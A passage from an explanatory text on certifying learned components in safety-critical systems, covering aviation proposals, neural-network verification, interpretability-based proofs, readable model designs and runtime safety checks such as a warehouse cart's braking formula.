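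Conventional software meets the same statistical limit, and DO-178C doesn't require developers to measure its failure rate. The standard relies on work on the requirements and the code. A simplified calculation shows how much that work can add. Suppose a program either has no dangerous fault or fails once in 10,000 hours on average, and it has run for 30,000 hours without failing. A faulty program would have about a 5% chance of running that long without failing. If engineers put the probability of a fault at 50% before testing, they should now put it at 4.7%. If reviews had already justified 99% confidence that the program had no dangerous fault, the probability of a fault falls to 0.05%. For a learned component, engineers need other evidence in place of those reviews.

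### What aviation bodies propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes learning assurance, a set of planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers must also show that the model meets its requirements, works on new data and tolerates disturbances. Conventional development is drawn as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues show how the agency adds a second V for data, training and checks of the trained model, turning the diagram into a W.

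Traceability means something different in this process. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that developers must document how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data through the training runs. These records would help an engineer find a batch of mislabelled images after a failure, but they wouldn't help her show that the network contains nothing beyond what the requirements call for, which was one of the two purposes of the old traceability links.

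EASA gives explanation a formal role. It distinguishes operational explainability, which helps pilots and other users interpret an output, from development explainability, which helps engineers and certifiers debug the model and justify its behaviour. Developers might choose an architecture that is easier to interpret, draw heatmaps of the parts of an image that affected the answer, or extract rules from the network. Where they can't fully understand the model's logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to compensate.

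The new evidence also has weaknesses. EASA asks developers for quantifiable bounds on how much a model's performance could drop on new data, but Galibert and colleagues warn that some measures used for such bounds correlate negatively with actual performance on new data. They also looked for ways to check that a dataset is complete and representative. They identified more than 15 factors that affect this and found no method that could isolate even some of them. The results still needed careful analysis by experts. EASA is understandably cautious, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only components that are below levels B and A and have learned from labelled examples before installation.

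These rules are still proposals. EASA's first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI date from November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. Their presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a first edition that goes no higher than level C and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use. The presentation acknowledges that people can't directly understand a complex model's design or trace it to what the aircraft needs. It proposes controlling the data and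 the development process and setting thresholds for performance. It treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance", which leaves little need to explain how the model works.

SAE International and EUROCAE aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. It has not appeared, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

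The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has begun with individual cases instead of a general standard. In one of the first, Collins Aerospace proposed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can in principle check its answer to any input by running the original. Collins described the network's design, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results. The pilot always makes the decision, and the function is only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence needed for approval. The FAA's general principles require that people be able to understand or oversee an AI system's decisions, and a pilot can oversee a recommendation without knowing how the network arrived at it.

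The FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reviews ways to verify learned components and monitor them in flight. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. The recommendations in its abstract don't include explaining a network's internals.

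### An argument for a runway network

A second FAA-sponsored report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026), examines a much more dangerous use, in which a hypothetical aircraft steers itself to the middle of the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and both wings each send images to a separate subsystem, where a network estimates the aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three estimates and instructs the autopilot. The researchers assume level A to test their argument severely.

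Their example network is tiny. It takes camera images reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and its later layers have 16, 8 and 8 units. They trained it on 179,327 simulated images and tested it on 26,396. The error, which combines the squared errors in distance and angle, was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud, but 15.7 at night. A version trained only on morning images had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night.

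The simulator recorded one image per second, so the whole test set covers little more than seven hours. Even if the network had made no dangerous mistakes and the images were independent, the 3/n rule would only give an upper limit on its failure rate of about one in 8,800 images. Successive images of the same runway are far from independent, so the test data support only a weaker limit.

Paul and colleagues therefore build an argument from three properties that the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the existing standards:

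- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want from the component.
- **Correctness:** the component meets its requirements in all foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the component that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity serves the same purpose as following links up from the code, and it is the hardest property to show for a network. Paul and colleagues accept that engineers can't always identify the parts of a network and trace them to requirements. They instead list the ways the component could contribute to a hazard, and require that something in the component or downstream of it prevents or limits each one.

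Their list includes images distorted by noise or tilt, for which they require training data that cover all known variations of that kind except deliberate attacks. It also includes images unlike anything in the training data, which a filter should block before they reach the network. But the network may still give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen, and no requirement on the network can rule that out. So they also require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row.

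This argument can be used today because it doesn't require explaining the network's internals. It depends on the list of failures, though, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. The check for disagreement can also miss an error. If all three subsystems use the same network, and it mistakes a strip of fresh tar for the centre line, they may all report the same wrong position, and the flight management system would then announce nothing.

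Interpretability could help here even if it explained only part of the network, because tests could check any hazard it suggested. For example, an engineer who found that the network responds to any long, dark edge could add tar strips to the list of hazards and test whether they are a real danger.

### How to prove what a network cannot do

For some requirements, engineers can prove that a network meets them for every input in a region, including those nobody has tested. Suppose a network has one input x, the aircraft's distance from the centre line, which can be anything from −1 to 1 metre. It has two neurons:

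- h₁ = x if x is positive, otherwise 0
- h₂ = −x if x is negative, otherwise 0

The output is y = h₁ + h₂, the size of the steering correction, and it must never exceed 1.5 degrees.

A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can start by bounding each neuron separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both neurons to be 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every possible x, so the correction never exceeds 1 degree.

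Each neuron that could be either on or off in the region can double the number of cases. 300 such neurons could give 2^300 cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical verifiers look for bounds tight enough to settle many cases at once, and split into separate cases only where necessary.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied an early verifier to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system originally looked up its advice in tables that took up 2 gigabytes, and its developers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce them in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. The verifier proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Across the ten properties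 tested, it proved that some held for certain networks, found inputs that violated others, and ran out of time on a few checks.

Finding a violation is also useful. The verifier returns the exact input that causes it, so an engineer can reproduce the failure every time, without waiting for it to happen in use.

This method suits the collision networks because each input is a quantity with a clear meaning, so people can write down the region of inputs they care about. Nobody can write down such a region for "every image of a runway". A common alternative is to take one image and prove that the network's output stays nearly the same if every pixel changes by a small amount. The proof covers slight noise in that image, but not a wet runway or a shadow.

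In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a team led by Sydney Katz partly got round this for the runway images that Paul and colleagues later used. They trained a second network to produce plausible camera images from the aircraft's position and a few other numbers, then joined it to the steering network. The combined network had only a few meaningful inputs, so they could prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre. The proof applies only to images that the second network can produce, and that network is itself a learned component.

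Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. The annual competition for them, VNN-COMP, has included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. But proofs about such large networks concern very small changes to single images, and language models have billions of weights. For the clinic's model, a more basic problem is that nobody can define the region of all messages that describe an emergency.

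A proof about a network also covers less than the system that uses it. The advice to turn right prevents a collision only if the sensors have placed the other aircraft correctly and the drone can turn in time. Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that a verifier can declare a network safe even though rounding on a real computer changes the network's answer. The same rounding makes a language model's answers vary at temperature 0.

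### Shorter proofs from an understood mechanism

A verifier normally has no information about how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such information makes proofs shorter. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then tried to prove how often the models were correct.

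There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them counts as a proof, but each additional number in the list makes that proof 64 times as long. The researchers had worked out that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Knowing this makes it possible to check the two steps separately, for example by calculating how much attention the largest number gets in the worst case when the next largest is close to it, without going through every complete list.

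"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 ways of proving a lower bound on a model's accuracy, using models trained with 151 different random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the model's mechanism, and more faithful explanations of that mechanism gave tighter bounds. This makes proof an unusually strict test of an explanation, because a proof built on a wrong explanation is still valid but guarantees too little accuracy to be mistaken for a success.

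The method has trouble with the small parts of a calculation that no explanation accounts for. Suppose 100 such parts can each shift the model's score by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out and shift the total by around 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for all of them shifting the score in the same direction, by a total of 1. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key obstacle, even in models this small. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained many error terms of the same kind, so a short proof about a chat model's behaviour is a long way off.

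### Whether performance is enough

Some people argue that good results are enough and nobody needs to understand the mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it reduced pain. Medical theories about why a treatment ought to work have also often been wrong, so he considers careful testing a better guide than a plausible mechanism.

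*The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argues that current methods can't reliably explain a model's decision about an individual patient, and recommends thorough validation instead. A later experiment by Karvonen and colleagues gives this view some support, since none of their three tools for reading activations improved predictions of what would change a model's behaviour.

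Judging learned components as we judge medicines would require much stronger evidence from AI developers than a score on held-out data. Before approval, a drug normally goes through trials on patients like those who will take it, often against a control group, and doctors report side effects afterwards. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink would do well on more pictures from the same clinics, and only a trial with unmarked skin would reveal the fault. A drug also remains the same molecule after its trial, but a retrained model is in effect a new drug and would need a new trial.

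The opposing view is that good test results can't show how a system will behave in conditions the tests left out. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, says that aircraft engineers have to find a model's limits, including in rare weather and unusual equipment failures, and show that those limits don't create unacceptable risks. An average score can't show this, but knowing what the model responds to would help.

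Much of the disagreement disappears once people say what failure rate they can accept. Suppose the clinic can tolerate one missed emergency in 1,000. Its engineer then needs to see the model sort about 3,000 independent emergency messages without a miss. If 5% of messages are emergencies, the engineer has to collect and label about 60,000 messages to get that many. That is a lot of work, but a group of clinics could do it. They would have to repeat the test when the model changes and keep checking for missed emergencies in case patients start to write differently.

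The same reasoning supports the limit that SAE International and EUROCAE chose. A failure-free test for a level C target takes 300,000 hours, which 100 test rigs could complete in about four months. The same rigs would need 34 years at level B and more than 3,000 years at level A. Performance evidence can therefore provide most of the support for the argument up to level C if the tests resemble real use, but not at levels B or A.

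Explanations can't yet fill the gap at those levels, because no method for reading a network's internals comes with an error rate anywhere near one in 10 million. For now, anyone who wants to use a network for such a function has to rely on a proof about a well-defined region, or on conventional parts of the system that keep the network's mistakes from causing harm, as the Therac-20's independent circuits did with software errors.

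## Choose designs that are easier to diagnose

The clinic's engineer had to search a finished network for the cause of a mistake. A team that hasn't built its system yet can make that search easier by choosing a model people can read, or by surrounding an unreadable model with code they can read. Either option makes the system less capable or requires more money or work.

### Models simple enough to read whole

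In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any separate explanation of an unreadable model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. She wants developers to train a readable model from the start. One of her example models uses three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product whose formula is secret.

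Suppose the clinic replaces free-text messages with a form and adds up points for the answers: 5 for chest pain, 3 for breathlessness, 2 if the problem began today and 2 if the patient is over 60. A total of 5 or more is urgent. This is an additive model, in which each input contributes separately to the score. If a doctor objects that breathlessness alone should be urgent, the engineer can raise its points from 3 to 5. The form has only 16 possible combinations of answers, so she can check them all and find that the change affects only one.

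Simple models can be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. An additive model can't represent the danger of combining two drugs that are harmless separately unless someone adds a term for that pair, and 20 inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) reviews when this matters. Additive models remain competitive with neural networks on data arranged in tables, particularly small ones, because each column means something by itself. Neural networks do better on images and text, where a single pixel or word means little without its neighbours.

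Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to data with meaningful inputs, so the two positions largely agree. But the most accurate models for tables are often boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, and hundreds of trees are hard to read together. A team with tabular data should train both a boosted-tree model and a readable one, then measure how much accuracy the readable one loses. For the clinic, the greater loss is that a form leaves out whatever patients would have written in their own words.

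### Networks with named concepts

The clinic could keep the free-text messages if a network read them and filled in the form. A concept bottleneck model does roughly this. Its first part predicts named concepts, such as "chest pain", and its second part calculates the answer from them.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the knee X-ray model that Lee and colleagues cite. It first predicts 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and then uses them to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.42, no worse than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, misidentifying 19.9% of the birds compared with 17.5%.

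If someone corrects a concept, the second part recalculates the answer. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with the values radiologists had recorded, the typical error fell to about 0.3. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how well a doctor would do while working with the model.

The concepts also help locate a fault. If the clinic's model misses "chest pain", the engineer should examine the part that reads messages. If every concept is right and the answer is still wrong, the fault is in the second part or the list lacks a concept. However, somebody has to label the concepts in the training data, and Lee and colleagues point out that concepts chosen by experts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

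### How information leaks past the concepts

This way of narrowing down a fault depends on each concept carrying only the information its name suggests. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that a concept may carry much more. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two outputs. Neither concept applied to any of the images, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

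The outputs were probabilities, so they may have differed slightly when one digit looked more like a four than another did. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 both mean "no", but the difference between them carries information about the digit's shape. This extra information is called leakage. Leakage tends to get worse when the list of concepts is incomplete, because training then rewards the model for passing the missing information through the concepts it has.

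Leakage can make a correction harmful. If a nurse changes "chest pain" from 0.6 to 1, she also deletes anything else that the 0.6 told the second part. Corrections can do harm even without leakage, when two mistakes cancel out. Take the message "my chest pain has gone, thank you". Suppose the rule is that chest pain is urgent unless it has stopped, and the model has missed both facts:

| Concepts corrected | Chest pain | Pain has stopped | Answer |
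|---|---|---|---|
| None | No (wrong) | No (wrong) | Routine (right) |
| Only the first | Yes | No (wrong) | Urgent (wrong) |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Routine (right) |

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often partial corrections do harm. The bird classifiers it tested had 50 named concepts and an extra unlabelled channel for other information. Even when the models had been trained to handle a correction of all 50 concepts, 91% of the random correction orders at some point made predictions worse on average than no corrections, though the increase in loss was small. Adding a training penalty on harmful single corrections reduced that share to 51% and the worst harm by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%.

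Developers can instead restrict each concept to yes or no, which removes most leakage. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start out much less accurate and improve slowly when experts correct only a few concepts. Some researchers therefore accept leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that it can be harmless if corrections leave the leaked information intact and each concept's information stays in its own place. However, the Verghese study proves that conditions of this kind don't guarantee that a correction will help. Before a clinic lets nurses correct concepts, its engineer should test the corrections nurses are likely to make, including incomplete ones.

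### Language models with most weights at zero

Nobody can list in advance all the concepts that a general language model needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make such a model readable by removing connections. They trained small models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had few connections, so an engineer tracing an output backwards would have far less to follow than in an ordinary, "dense" network.

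The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

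Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another, and reading it revealed a fault. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested. In 40 tokens they give only 0.05, so it treats the list as flat. The researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is better evidence than the size of the circuit because the researchers tested it on the complete model.

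Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce a leading model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the special training a downside that they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

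They suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, perhaps only on a narrow but important task, with small networks that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the value that represents the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one, which then became much more likely to use the other mark.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) also found smaller circuits in sparse models on most of the tasks tested, but questioned whether they show how the model works. Drori tested the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. A search that can choose which parts to remove may therefore build a mechanism that the model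 never used. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training, and says that setting the removed parts to zero instead of their average may have made it worse.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied sparse models without searching for circuits. They removed single weights and asked a language model for a short rule describing when each one mattered. In two sparse models, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights had a rule that reliably held on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable short rule.

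A related design limits how many neurons can be active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 87% accuracy when they would be active, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text about as well. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the dense one. Both models were tiny and trained on children's stories.

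### Put the learned part inside a readable system

A team that needs an ordinary network can still limit how much of the system depends on it. The learned part should do only what the team can't write as code. At the clinic, a model could extract symptoms from a message, and ordinary code could apply the rules for urgency. The team should also define exactly what the learned part receives and returns, including units and permitted values, so that code can reject anything else.

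Ordinary code can then check each output before the system acts on it and switch to a simpler controller if the check fails. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes this arrangement for conventional software. One of its examples is the Boeing 777, which has a backup controller based on the older 747's.

Take a warehouse cart whose network looks at camera images and requests a speed between 0 and 3 metres per second, ten times a second. A separate laser sensor measures the distance d to the nearest obstacle. The cart can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If w is the higher of the current and requested speeds, the code allows the request only if

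0.1w + w²/4 ≤ d

The first term is the distance the cart can travel before the next check, and the second is its braking distance. At 3 metres per second, the cart needs 0.3 + 2.25 = 2.55 metres. If the network outputs that speed with an obstacle 2 metres away, the code rejects it and brakes. The cart always has enough room to brake, because the previous check ensured it. This argument holds for any network, as long as the sensor reading is correct, the brakes work as specified and the obstacle stands still.

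| Fault | Does the check catch it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The network requests a dangerous speed, for whatever reason | Yes | |
| The network returns nothing, or a number outside the range | Yes, if the code treats this as a failed check | |
| The laser misses a glass door | No | A different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound |
| A person walks towards the cart | Not reliably | Adding the distance the person could cover |
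| A wet floor halves the braking | Not reliably, because the cart needs 4.8 metres from full speed | Assuming wet floors in the formula |
| The cart goes to the wrong shelf at a safe speed | No | Comparing its position with the order |

A stricter check limits what the system can do. With 2 metres clear, the formula allows about 2.6 metres per second, but if the team assumes a wet floor, the limit drops to 1.9 even when the floor is dry. Frequent false alarms also tempt people to weaken a check, as Uber did when it suppressed emergency braking for one second. The fallback itself has to be safe, too. A cart can stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a second controller that can fly it.

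The arrangement works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Code can easily calculate a braking distance, but it can't check whether a message describes an emergency without understanding the message. The clinic can send any answer other than "urgent" or "routine" to a nurse, but that won't catch an urgent message labeled "routine".

Each rejected request also helps with diagnosis, because the check has caught an error before it became a failure. If the code saves the image, the sensor readings and the requested speed, an engineer can run the network again on the same input. The engineer should also count the rejections, because a safeguard can hide a fault. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept its software fault from harming patients, but the fault went unnoticed until somebody asked why the fuses kept blowing.
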